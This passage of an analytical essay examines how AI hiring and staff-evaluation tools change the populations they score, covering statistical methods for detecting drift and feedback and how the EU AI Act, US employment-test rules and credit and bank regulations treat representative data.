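Fybish and Susnjak distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes, from concept shift, in which the same features come to predict a different outcome. Gower-Winter and colleagues' generator made some kinds of case more or less common but never changed a case's outcome, so their simulations provide little evidence about concept shift, such as when training makes the same employees more successful.

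The method assumes that people respond within one period. With periods of 1,000 cases, the example firm would need a century to collect 100,000 applications. A large vendor or job platform might collect that many, but it would have to turn good applicants away solely because of the pattern, which would be hard to justify in hiring. The harm would be smaller in job advertising, where the arbitrary decision is only who sees an advertisement.

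### Estimating the distribution map

Comparing results with and without the tool shows whether it has an effect, but the vendor needs an estimate of the distribution map to predict the effect of a different model.

For the performance tool, the vendor could add a random adjustment to the scores that managers see. Suppose it shows a score of 0.3 for 400 randomly chosen employees and 0.9 for another 400, and 45% of the first group and 75% of the second get good reviews. The rate of good reviews rises by 0.3 when the score rises by 0.6, so a straight line through the two results has a slope of 0.5 and gives a rate of $0.3+0.5\theta$ for a score $\theta$. The vendor can then work out, without waiting years, that retraining would settle at 0.6, where the score equals the rate.

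The 95% range for the slope is about 0.39 to 0.61. If the vendor used scores closer together, such as 0.5 and 0.7, the range would be 0.16 to 0.84, which is too wide to be very useful. The more informative experiment therefore treats people more unequally. Managers would also have to know that some scores are adjusted, which may make them trust all the scores less.

The result depends on the assumed relationship between score and success. If managers train everyone who scores 0.5 or higher, the success rate is 20% at a score of 0.3 and 80% at 0.9, and a straight line through those points misses both of the true stable scores, 0.2 and 0.8. Testing more scores would show the jump at 0.5 but would need more people. The vendor controls the scores and the employer has the reviews, so again neither could run this test alone. Mapping how applicants respond would be harder still, since the vendor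 would have to use different models in separate labour markets.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An auditor who follows a tool over time will want to check it often, but testing each month's new data at the usual 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues run their test only once, at the end, partly to avoid this problem.

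A sequential test solves it by accumulating evidence in a single number. The auditor chooses in advance what the data should look like if nothing has changed, with probabilities $p_0$, and what a worrying change would look like, with probabilities $p_1$. The number starts at 1, and each new observation $x_i$ multiplies it by the ratio of the two:

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

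If nothing has changed, the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks (Ville's inequality).

Suppose the firm wants to know whether group B's share of applications has fallen from 50% to 40%. Each application from B multiplies the number by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and each one from A by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If the share is 40%, the number will typically reach 20 after about 150 applications, less than two months' worth. If the share has fallen only to 45%, the number will hardly grow, so the auditor should run several tests with different values of $p_1$ and average their results.

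This test detects a change but not its cause. Combining it with the comparison group can also identify the cause. Suppose the firm tosses a coin for each employee to decide whether managers see the score. If seeing it makes no difference, each good review is equally likely to come from either group, whatever happens to the economy. If visible scores double the success rate from 30% to 60%, two thirds of the good reviews will come from employees whose scores managers saw. The auditor multiplies the number by 4/3 for each good review from that group and by 2/3 for each one from the other group. The number should reach 20 after roughly 55 good reviews, which takes about 120 employees.

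The calculations need only a running log, so the employer, the vendor or an outside auditor could do them. Whoever does them must set the probabilities before seeing the data.

### Simulation before deployment

All these methods require a tool that is already in use, but *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to look for problems earlier. The developer supplies a data set that represents the population, a measure of fairness, the design choices being considered, and a model of how people might change in response to decisions. If the developer does not know how strongly people respond, the program tries several values.

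It then simulates the system and its population many times for each combination, and uses a regression to find which choices and uncertainties matter most. To limit the work, it can run a small set of combinations that still includes every pair of settings. For ten yes-or-no choices, 12 combinations can replace the full 1,024.

In a simulation of predictive policing, average inequality in police allocation between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. How often the police discovered crime outside the predicted hotspots mattered most, explaining 69% of the variation. For an employer, the comparable factor might be how many people it hires without the tool. In a simulation of a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, the type of model explained 97% of the variation, so its developers could worry much less about the other factors.

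In the lending simulation, the measure of long-run fairness was the greatest increase in the gap between the groups' approval rates. The profit-seeking lender came out as fairer than one that had to satisfy equal opportunity, but a lender that starts with a large gap can score well on this measure by keeping it.

She and colleagues argue that the model of the population need not be accurate, because its purpose is to show which factors deserve attention. That is reasonable as long as the responses the developer tried include the true one. None of their three cases concerns hiring, but a vendor of a hiring tool could build such a model before sale, varying the cut-off, the frequency of retraining, the number of random hires, and guesses about how quickly rejected groups stop applying. After launch, it could focus on checking the guesses that mattered.

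### Which method covers which effect

Few employers would need every method. Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix that weighs the strength of a tool's influence against the severity of its impact to guide how much to intervene. The choice of method also depends on which of the three effects in the table an employer suspects.

| Method | Hidden outcomes | Changed outcomes | Changed applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
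| Yearly impact ratio | No | No | No |
| Logging and replay | No | No | Shows the change but not its cause |
| Random comparison group | Only if the firm also hires some people the tool rejects | Yes | No |
| Staggered roll-out | No | Yes | Yes, if there are enough sites |
| Checkerboard test | No | Untested | Yes, with very many applicants |
| Estimated distribution map | No | Yes | Only with different models in separate labour markets |
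| Sequential test | No | Yes, with a random comparison group | Shows the change but not its cause |
| Simulation | Possible effects only | Possible effects only | Possible effects only |

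## Legal duties that continue after deployment

An auditor can measure how a tool changes its applicants only if the vendor and the employer keep the right records and share them. Most companies will probably do that only if the law requires it. Several articles of the EU AI Act impose duties after a sale. For hiring and evaluation tools, these articles start to apply in December 2027, along with Article 10. American rules on employment tests and credit scores, and European rules on bank models, have combined representative samples with renewal for much longer.

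### Monitoring after the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk through "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, add any that later monitoring reveals, and take measures against them. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

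The foreseeable risks of the example firm's tool include rejected groups ceasing to apply and an early underestimate becoming permanent, since published research describes both. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the technical information it supplies. The vendor could build in an option to select some applicants at random and explain why it matters, but it could not make the firm hire anyone.

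Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include the programs that applicants use to write their CVs.

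Those requirements include Article 10, which is the best textual basis for arguing that training data must stay representative. In the fifth year, the vendor would find that group B makes up 50% of its training data but 30% of the firm's applicants. If that breaches Article 10, then Article 20 requires the vendor to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool.

The counterargument is that Article 10(1) requires a provider to have *developed* the system on suitable data. The vendor did that before the first sale, and applicants' later behaviour doesn't change it. On this reading, the mismatch matters only if it damages something the Act requires throughout the life cycle, such as consistent accuracy under Article 15(1). This reading fits the wording of Article 10 better, but it makes the duty depend on accuracy figures that selective labels can distort.

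The vendor needs information that the employer holds. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant". No article expressly requires the employer to send the vendor its yearly performance reviews, so the vendor would have to obtain them by contract and comply with data protection law.

The rule on logs is also a poor fit for employment. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A firm that scores applicants in January and reviews the hires in December cannot compare the scores with the reviews if it deletes the scores in July. Arguably, only a longer period is appropriate for a hiring tool, but an employer could easily treat six months as enough.

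The Act originally told the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with non-binding guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Meanwhile, a vendor could set its own threshold in its plan, such as promising to investigate whenever a group's share of applicants differs from its share of the training data by more than 10 points. At the example firm, a steady fall from 50% to 30% would prompt an investigation about halfway through.

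### Does a tool retrained once a year "continue to learn"?

The EU AI Act's most direct rule on feedback loops is Article 15(4), which covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Providers must develop these systems so as to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable mitigation.

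A tool that adjusts its own parameters after every hire is clearly covered. The example firm's vendor instead keeps its model fixed all year, and each January its engineers train a new version on the latest records, test it and release it.

Paragraph 4 probably does not cover this, because the tool does not learn while the firm is using it. Recital 12 of the Act describes adaptiveness after deployment as a self-learning capacity that lets a system change while in use, but here people make the change outside the system. Another reason is that Article 10(2)(f) separately addresses outputs that influence future inputs, and it applies to every provider that trains a model, however rarely.

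The argument for applying the rule to yearly retraining rests on the rule's purpose. The firm is updating one product, and the feedback loop works the same way whoever starts the training. In the earlier performance example, the score would have risen whether a script or an engineer ran the training. If human involvement were enough for an exemption, a vendor could avoid the rule by retraining every night and having an employee approve each release.

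The narrower reading fits the words better when engineers actually test and approve each version, and the wider one is more convincing the more automatic the process is. EU courts give weight to a law's purpose, so a vendor that relies on the narrower reading takes some risk. Under either reading, the records behind each new version must meet Article 10, but the wider reading requires the vendor to do more about feedback. Under Article 10(2)(g), it must take "appropriate" measures against biases it has identified, whereas under Article 15(4) it must reduce the risk as far as possible.

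Paragraph 4 has two other limits, even for systems that clearly continue to learn. If a court read "input" as strictly as the Act defines "input data", the paragraph would cover changes in who applies but not the missing reviews of rejected applicants. The lawmakers probably meant to cover both, since a learning system takes in both. The paragraph also concerns "possibly biased" outputs, but the Act does not define bias. A provider might therefore check only calibration, and the stable scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in the earlier example would pass.

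A tool that never changes falls outside paragraph 4 on any reading, even if it drives half its applicants away.

### Planned changes and new assessments

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider had not "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

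Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. This applies to changes in the system "and its performance", so a plan to keep learning from new hires is probably not enough. The provider would also have to state how much the system's performance may change. Article 13 requires the provider to tell the employer about such changes.

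A vendor that retrains its tool offline may have an easier time. If the tool does not "continue to learn", the vendor can rely on the general definition, which depends only on whether the vendor planned the change.

| How the vendor updates the tool | Does Article 15(4) cover feedback? | Is a new assessment necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It never does | No | No |
| The tool adjusts itself in use, within limits set in advance | Yes | No |
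| Engineers retrain it yearly, as the first assessment planned | Disputed | Probably not |
| Engineers retrain it without having planned to | Disputed | Yes, if the change affects compliance |

The definition of modification covers changes to the system. If the example firm's applicants change but the tool does not, no new assessment is triggered, even though a change in applicants is the event most likely to make the training data unrepresentative. Only the provider's own monitoring can detect that change.

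An employer can also become responsible for the data, because under Article 25(1)(b) a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. An employer that retrained the tool on its own staff records, in a way the vendor had not planned, might have to show that those records meet Article 10. The original vendor would then have to cooperate and supply documentation.

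Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, including procedures for handling modifications. Digital Policy Alert lists a harmonised standard for such systems, EN 18286:2026, as applicable from 14 October 2026. Article 17's item on data management covers only operations a provider performs before, and for the purpose of, putting a system on the market or into service.

### The employer's duty over input data

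Article 26(4) requires the employer itself to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", to the extent that it controls them. A single application cannot be representative, so the duty makes sense only for all the applications that a firm puts through the tool, taken together.

The example firm controls some of this flow because it decides where to advertise, which questions to put on the form, and whether some applicants bypass the tool. It would probably breach the duty if it used a tool designed for all applicants only on those whom staff had recommended. It does not control whether people in group B choose to apply. It arguably influences that choice by rejecting them, but influence is weaker than control, and the Act does not explain how to distinguish the two.

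If the deployer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines that term, it must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority. Under Article 74(12), authorities can get full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data where they need it. To judge whether the data still match the people being scored, they would also need the applications the employer has recently received. Because vendors of employment tools assess their own compliance, an authority is likely to look at a drifting tool only after a complaint or an incident. The exemption for older systems also covers these later duties.

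### American rules on employment tests

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. One way to validate a test is to show that its scores are related to job performance.

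In such a study, the people tested should, as far as feasible, be "representative of the candidates normally available in the relevant labor market". This target differs from the one in Article 10. In the fifth year, 30% of the example firm's applicants come from group B, but B may still make up half of the people in the region who could do the job. A provider that looks only at the firm's applicants would aim for 30%. Under the American wording, the target would stay at half, so the data would not look better if the tool discouraged people from applying.

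Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure that satisfies the four-fifths rule, for example with an impact ratio of 0.9, can still have adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants of one race, sex or ethnic group. The yearly audit that New York City requires has no equivalent provision.

Under another provision, which resembles the hidden-score experiment, employers should make sure that test scores "do not enter into any judgments of employee adequacy" that the study uses to measure performance. A manager who knows that someone scored badly may rate that person lower, and the test will seem to have predicted the rating. Hiding the scores from the raters prevents this. It does not help if managers have already used the scores to decide who gets training, because even accurate ratings may then reflect the effect of the scores on training.

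Employers must also keep their evidence current. The Guidelines set no interval and state that there are "no absolutes" on when a study is out of date. They tell employers to consider all the circumstances, including "changes in the relevant labor market and the job".

The Guidelines also limit what an employer has to do. An employer needs no validity study if a procedure has no adverse impact, so most of these rules apply only after someone finds adverse impact. The Guidelines "do not require a user to hire or promote persons" to make a study possible, so a firm that never hires from group B has no duty to find out how members of that group would perform.

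### Credit scores and bank models

The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) implements the US law against discrimination in lending. Its definition of a sound credit scoring system requires data on both creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied "within a reasonable preceding period of time". The lender must also revalidate the system periodically and adjust it "as necessary to maintain predictive ability". A lender that buys a system must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them.

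The relevant population is recent applicants, including those a lender would turn down. Lenders can come closer to covering this population than employers can, because credit files often show how a rejected applicant repaid other creditors. The official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2014) version of the regulation suggests checking whether recent applications still resemble those the lender used to validate the system. This standard test for drift was in common use long before machine-learning tools for hiring.

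The consequences of not meeting the definition are mild. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that the definition matters only if a system takes the applicant's age into account. A lender may still use a system that doesn't meet it, but the regulation then treats the system as judgmental, which gives the lender less freedom to consider age. The representative sample is therefore a condition for that extra freedom, which makes the rule easier to accept but less protective than a general duty would be.

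European bank rules use a narrower population. With their supervisor's approval, banks may use their own models to estimate credit risk, and therefore how much capital they must hold. Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the data behind such a model to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers or exposures. It also requires banks to validate the model regularly, comparing its output with actual outcomes. Rejected applicants are rightly excluded for this purpose because a bank can't lose money on a loan it never made.

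Article 179 of the same regulation requires that the lending standards in force when a bank collected its data be comparable with its current ones. If a bank used to lend only to people with secure jobs and now lends to anyone, its old default rates are a poor guide to future defaults, even if its borrowers look the same on paper. Employment law has no such requirement, but the example firm could do the equivalent by recording how it chose the 200 people in its old files and checking whether it still chooses that way. In older guidance, the OCC, a US bank regulator, similarly asks banks to check that the population behind a scoring model resembles their current customers, and to keep the original figures for later comparison.

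| Rule | Population the data should match | When to renew the evidence | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People on whom the provider intends the system to be used | Continuous monitoring, with no fixed interval | Correction or withdrawal |
| Uniform Guidelines | Candidates normally available in the labour market | When circumstances make a study out of date | The employer loses a defence if the test has adverse impact |
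| Regulation B | Recent applicants, creditworthy or not | Periodically | Less freedom to use age |
| EU bank capital rules | The bank's actual borrowers or exposures | In a regular cycle, with a supervisor's review at least every three years | The supervisor can limit or revoke permission |

As these rules show, lawmakers have dealt with changing populations before, usually by naming a population and requiring fresh evidence. None of the four specifies a numerical threshold for how closely the evidence must match the population. Only the bank rules schedule regular reviews by an outside authority, and they apply to a small number of closely supervised firms with many loans to count.

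New evidence works well when the change comes from outside, as when a recession brings in more experienced applicants and a new study of recent hires corrects the model. It works much less well when the tool caused the change. An employer that revalidated the tool with stable scores of 0.2 and 0.8 would get a good result every year from a current, properly sampled study. The Guidelines' rule on keeping scores away from raters and Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act are the provisions here that most directly address a tool's influence on its own evidence, but neither requires the employer to observe what would have happened without the tool.

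### The American rules in December 2026

The Uniform Guidelines are part of the law on disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact.

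The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. The office considers tests presumptively job-related and says an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It calls the validation rules onerous, counting 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance. One item is any adjustment for a restricted range of scores, which is among the few places where the law deals with applicants the employer rejected.

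If courts accepted this view, an employer would have little legal reason to keep its validity evidence representative or current. The opinion also requires strict proof that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. A worker who claims that a tool gradually discouraged a group from applying would find this hard to prove, because separating the tool's effect from the labour market's takes an experiment, such as a staggered roll-out, that only the employer or vendor can run.

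The opinion's argument about cost is serious. A small firm cannot easily produce a study with dozens of documented elements, and a firm that fears liability may adjust its hiring until the group numbers look right. But these problems are as much a reason for simpler studies, or for vendors to carry out studies for many clients, as for presuming that every test works.

The opinion describes the Guidelines as "still in effect today" and does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The opinion also does not address age discrimination claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned that employers should not take the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their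 selection tools.

Federal enforcement had already weakened after a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from their enforcement work. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on it, and that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected, citing the growing use of AI tools in employment. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that existing civil rights law is one of the few tools for holding employers to account until Congress acts. As a result of the federal changes, enforcement now depends largely on workers who sue, and they rarely know how a tool scored anyone else.

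Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidance on hiring practices that unintentionally discriminate. The description fits the Uniform Guidelines, which appear to have remained formally in place in early December, though with little federal enforcement.

The government is also giving up data that could show changes in a population. Since 1966, federal rules have required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (ABC News, 2026) reported in July that the EEOC wanted to abolish these yearly reports, which tens of thousands of companies file. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reported in December that the commission had voted 2–1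 to end them. The reports covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not have shown who had stopped applying. But they gave the agency yearly data on each reporting employer, produced independently of any vendor.

Some states have moved the other way. In California, regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Whether an employer tested for bias, and how recently, is now relevant in a discrimination case. Employers must also keep the systems' data for four years, long enough to compare a score with several yearly reviews. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and to require them to notify workers of its use. Neither state sets a standard for training data, so an employer could meet its duties with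 a tool trained on an old or narrow sample, as long as nobody proves that the results discriminate.

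## The argument that the requirement cannot be met

Some critics doubt the EU AI Act's assumption that a provider can find sufficiently representative data if it tries. *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (Liza, 2022) argues that no theory can determine how much data a deep-learning system needs, so nobody can verify that a data set is complete. It quotes an earlier critic, Fiazza, who wrote of the data criteria that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that the criteria conflict with basic statistical concepts, and that even a perfect data set would go out of date as the world changed or as people tried to influence the model.

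Both works discuss the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required data to be representative, complete and free of errors without qualification. The final Act softened all three, so some of the criticism no longer applies. A stronger argument starts from the tool's own effect on the data. Neither work makes the argument in this form, which combines their doubts with the theory of performative prediction:

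1. The law requires data that are representative of the people on whom the tool will be used.
2. Using the tool changes those people or their outcomes.
3. Data collected before the launch describe the earlier situation.
4. Authorities judge compliance against the later one.

Therefore no data set available at launch complies.

If the argument were right, no selection tool with a noticeable effect could lawfully reach the market, even one that helped everybody. But the Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk rather than prohibiting them, so lawmakers evidently thought that some could comply. EU courts also tend to avoid interpretations that leave a provision with no practical use. Both points suggest that at least one premise is wrong, but they don't show which one.

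### "Sufficiently" and "intended"

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 10(3) refers to the people in relation to whom the system "is intended to be used", and the words "will be used" do not appear in the article. The vendor of the example firm's hiring tool intends it for applicants from both groups, and that intention doesn't change when group B sends fewer applications. In the technical literature, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) instead holds that test data must represent the distribution on which the model will be used, because the test results would otherwise be a poor guide to real performance.

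Even on that view, the data only have to be sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Suppose the tool ranks applicants by their group's estimated success rate. If the estimates for both groups are right, the ranking is the same whether group B makes up 50% or 30% of the training data. The mix of applicants could therefore change a good deal before the training data stopped being sufficiently representative.

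Test data are more sensitive to the mix. Suppose the tool misjudges 10% of applicants from A and 30% of those from B. Its average error is 20% on a test file with equal numbers from each group, but 16% among the fifth year's applicants, 30% of whom come from B. Whether a 4-point gap matters depends on the accuracy the provider has promised.

A change in what the characteristics predict is much more serious. In the step example, two equally able groups of staff ended up with success rates of 80% and 20% because managers gave training only to people with scores of at least 0.5. Data collected before the tool was introduced would be wrong about almost everyone, and errors of 30 points would exceed any sensible threshold. The qualifiers in Article 10 defeat the argument when a tool's effects are small, but they help little when the tool changes outcomes sharply.

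### How much the tool changes, and where

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a coin whose bias depends on one feature and on the model's own prediction. In an employment version, 70% of staff with a certificate succeed, compared with 30% of those without one. After the vendor trains on these records and launches the tool, each group's success rate moves further from 50% by $\varepsilon$ times 20 percentage points, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback and 20 points is the distance from 50% that the model predicts for each group.

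With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the rates become 70.2% and 29.8%. A sample of 1,000 people with certificates would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so the vendor could not detect the change. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, the rates become 75% and 25%, and the vendor could detect the change with a sample of that size. Using almost any tool probably changes people, but this supports the argument only when the change is large enough to matter.

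Selective labels don't change the applicant pool, and human recruiters who made the same choices would leave the same gap in the records. Records from random hiring before the tool's launch would still describe the applicants correctly afterwards. Selective labels are a serious obstacle to compliance, but they don't support the claim that the tool makes compliance impossible.

A single small employer has little influence on who applies. The argument is strongest for tools that evaluate staff, where a score can determine who gets training, and for hiring tools that many employers share.

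### Pilots and forecasts

A provider can collect some data on the later situation before it sells the tool. Article 60 of the Act allows tests of such systems in real conditions, normally for up to six months, extendable once by another six, and participants must give informed consent. If the vendor of the staff tool ran a pilot for a full year, it would see success rates of 80% and 20%. It would then have records from before the launch that describe staff as the tool had changed them.

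The pilot is limited because people who consent to it may differ from those who don't, and because it would end before the year-end reviews without the extension. A pilot at one employer also cannot show what happens when 25 of the 50 employers that someone applies to adopt the same tool.

Forecasts can fill part of the gap. In the certificate example with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, a vendor that knew the strength of the feedback could calculate that repeated retraining would settle at success rates of about 77% and 23%, and weight its records to match. But such a forecast can cause what it predicts. If the vendor of the staff tool forecast a 20% success rate for group B and trained the tool on that figure, group B would get no training and the forecast would come true.

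Economists had the same dispute about forecasts. Those whom Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite against Morgenstern showed that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes. By the same reasoning, a data set can match the population that results from using its AI system.

A provider must still find that data set. Perdomo points out that the economists proved only that a suitable forecast exists, and he supplies a method for finding one. The method learns from people who have already received predictions, so it requires some deployment. One of his guarantees covers rules that add up $d$ yes-or-no features. After $n$ people, the remaining error is at most a sum whose first term is $10\sqrt{d/n}$. With ten features, that term falls to 0.1 only after 100,000 people. A real tool might need far fewer people, since this is a worst-case guarantee, but a firm with 100 reviews a year could not rely on the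 guarantee.

### When the data have to match

Article 10(1) requires the provider to have "developed" the system "on the basis of" suitable data. This is most naturally judged when the provider builds and sells the system, so the claim that authorities judge compliance against the later population fails. The best reason to judge it later as well is the monitoring duty in Article 72. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* also connects Article 10 with the accuracy duties in Article 15, and examines how a provider can make its samples resemble the groups of people the tool will be used on after deployment. Deman (2026) treats Article 10 as one of the five provisions most central to bias, along with Articles 9, 14, 15 and 86.

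Even if the requirement also covers the later population, a mismatch in the fifth year would trigger a duty to correct the system, but it would not prove that the provider broke the law in the first year. Many products can meet a safety rule when new and need repair later, which does not make the rule impossible to meet. Article 10(2)(h) also requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and how they can address them, which makes sense only if lawmakers thought that providers could close at least some gaps.

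The argument therefore fails as a general proof, but a narrower claim still holds. If a tool strongly changes outcomes, a fixed data set will stop matching the people it describes, and the provider cannot be sure at launch how soon this will happen.

### Five readings of the target population

Much of the dispute comes from the vagueness of the word "population", which has at least five possible readings. No court or authority has chosen between them, so the comparison is an argument about what each would imply, not an account of settled law.

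Two cases are useful for testing them. In the first, the hiring firm's vendor can choose in the fifth year between an older file, in which half the records are from group B, and a recent one, in which 30% are. Assume the outcomes in both files are accurate. In the second, suppose that before the staff tool was launched, managers chose half of each group for training regardless of ability, so that 50% of each group succeeded. The vendor can use those older records or recent ones, which show success rates of 80% and 20%.

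| Target population | Hiring tool, fifth year | Staff tool with the cut-off | Could the provider prove a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before deployment | The older file passes | The older records pass | Yes for group shares, but not for the outcomes of people the firm rejected |
| The current applicant pool or staff | The recent file passes | The recent records pass | Yes, with the same exception |
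| People at a stable model | Depends on the mix that remains once applications settle | The recent records pass, and so would three other patterns | Not at launch without a pilot or a reliable forecast |
| People as they would be without the tool | The older file probably passes | The older records pass | Only with an experiment |
| No fixed population, but a duty to keep checking | Either file, if the vendor investigates the fall | Either file, if checks began before launch | Yes, but only that it checked |

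The pre-deployment reading fits the words "developed on the basis of" best, and it gives the provider a fixed target. But under it, the older hiring file would pass even if a recession, rather than the tool, had completely changed the firm's applicants. It also leaves open which deployment counts. If each new version resets the date, the target for the staff tool's second version is a workforce with success rates of 80% and 20%, and the first version's effect becomes the baseline. If the date never resets, the vendor must keep matching people from before the first version, even after the job has changed.

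Data that match the current pool give the most accurate picture of the people the tool now scores, and an employer can check the group shares by counting applications. Under this reading, however, it does not matter whether applicants left for a better job market or because the tool kept rejecting people like them. The older hiring file would also fail the requirement, although it may contain more evidence about group B than the recent one.

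The stable-model reading works tolerably if there is only one stable model. In the earlier example where success rose steadily with the score, retraining settled at a 60% success rate, so the provider would at least have one target. With the cut-off, each group can settle at either 20% or 80%, so there are four stable patterns. All four satisfy the reading, whether both groups mostly succeed, both mostly fail, or either one falls behind.

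The most direct way to deal with feedback is to compare the data with what they would have been without the tool. Suppose that four of the firm's eight offices never adopt the hiring tool. After five years, group B submits 45% of the applications at those offices and 30% at the offices that use the tool. The target for B's share would be about 45%, so the recent file would fail. But if the change in B's share typically varies between offices by 4 points, the estimate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and the target could be anywhere from 38% to 52%.

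A world without the tool isn't necessarily fair either. The firm's recruiters used to hire 18% of applicants from A and 2% of those from B, which may have discouraged people in B just as much.

In the staff example, training the tool on data from the world without it would also make its predictions wrong. A model trained on success rates of 50% would give everyone a score of 0.5. Everyone would then get the training and 80% would succeed, so the scores would be 30 percentage points too low. The staff would benefit, but the provider could be in breach of the accuracy duty in Article 15.

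The good result is also fragile, because the true rate is exactly at the cut-off. If the vendor estimated each group's rate from 100 employees whose scores it had hidden from managers, there would be about an even chance that one group's estimate fell below 0.5 and the other's did not. Only one group would then get the training, even though the vendor had sampled the right population correctly. Better data can't fix this problem, because it comes from the cut-off.

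A duty to keep checking avoids the impossibility argument, because it requires the vendor to carry out checks, not to achieve a match. But a vendor that started checking the staff tool in the third year would find the same success rates, 80% and 20%, every year and see nothing to investigate. Checks are useful only if the vendor has a record of the situation before the launch.

The Act's wording seems to fit a combination of two approaches best. When building the tool, the provider would match its data to people from before the first deployment, and it would then investigate later changes under its monitoring duties. This would leave open whether each new version needs a new target. A provider that combines them should state the population and the date in its technical documentation, since an authority can't otherwise check the match.

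### Tools that pass too easily

The requirement may also be too easy for a provider to meet, because the tool can change people until they match its data.

The example firm's original file of 200 hires contains 20 people from group B, or 10%. At launch, half of the applicants come from B, so the file is unrepresentative of them. But if the tool's rejections eventually reduced B to 100 of the firm's 1,000 applications, the file's group shares would exactly match those of the applicant pool, even though nobody had improved the data.

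The tool's test results would improve too. With error rates of 10% for group A and 30% for group B, its average error was 20% when the groups were equal in size. It would fall to 12% once group B made up a tenth of the applicants, because most of the people for whom the tool was less accurate would have left the applicant pool.

The effect on outcomes is harder to notice. Perdomo describes predictions as indistinguishable when a set of statistical tests cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones that follow the predictions. An auditor could try this with the staff tool by taking 100 people with a score of 0.8 and simulating an outcome for each, with an 80% chance of success. About 80 people would succeed in both the simulated and the real outcomes. The two would also match at a score of 0.2. The tool would appear to explain 36% of the variance in success, compared with none when the groups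 performed alike, but only because the scores determined who received training.

Someone who saw only these records might conclude that the tool was excellent and had no influence on anyone. Perdomo warns against that inference. His worst case, described in the section on predictions, shows that a tool can pass every such test and still have the largest possible error.

An authority can address this problem under Article 10(2)(f) rather than the requirement that data be "representative". That provision requires providers to look for biases that arise when outputs influence later inputs, and recital 67 refers to biases that appear once a system is in use. A file can therefore satisfy paragraph 3 while the provider breaches paragraph 2. The remedy may also lie outside the data. For the staff tool, the obvious measure is to change how managers allocate training. The vendor can recommend this,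 but only the employer can do it.

### The case for keeping a static requirement

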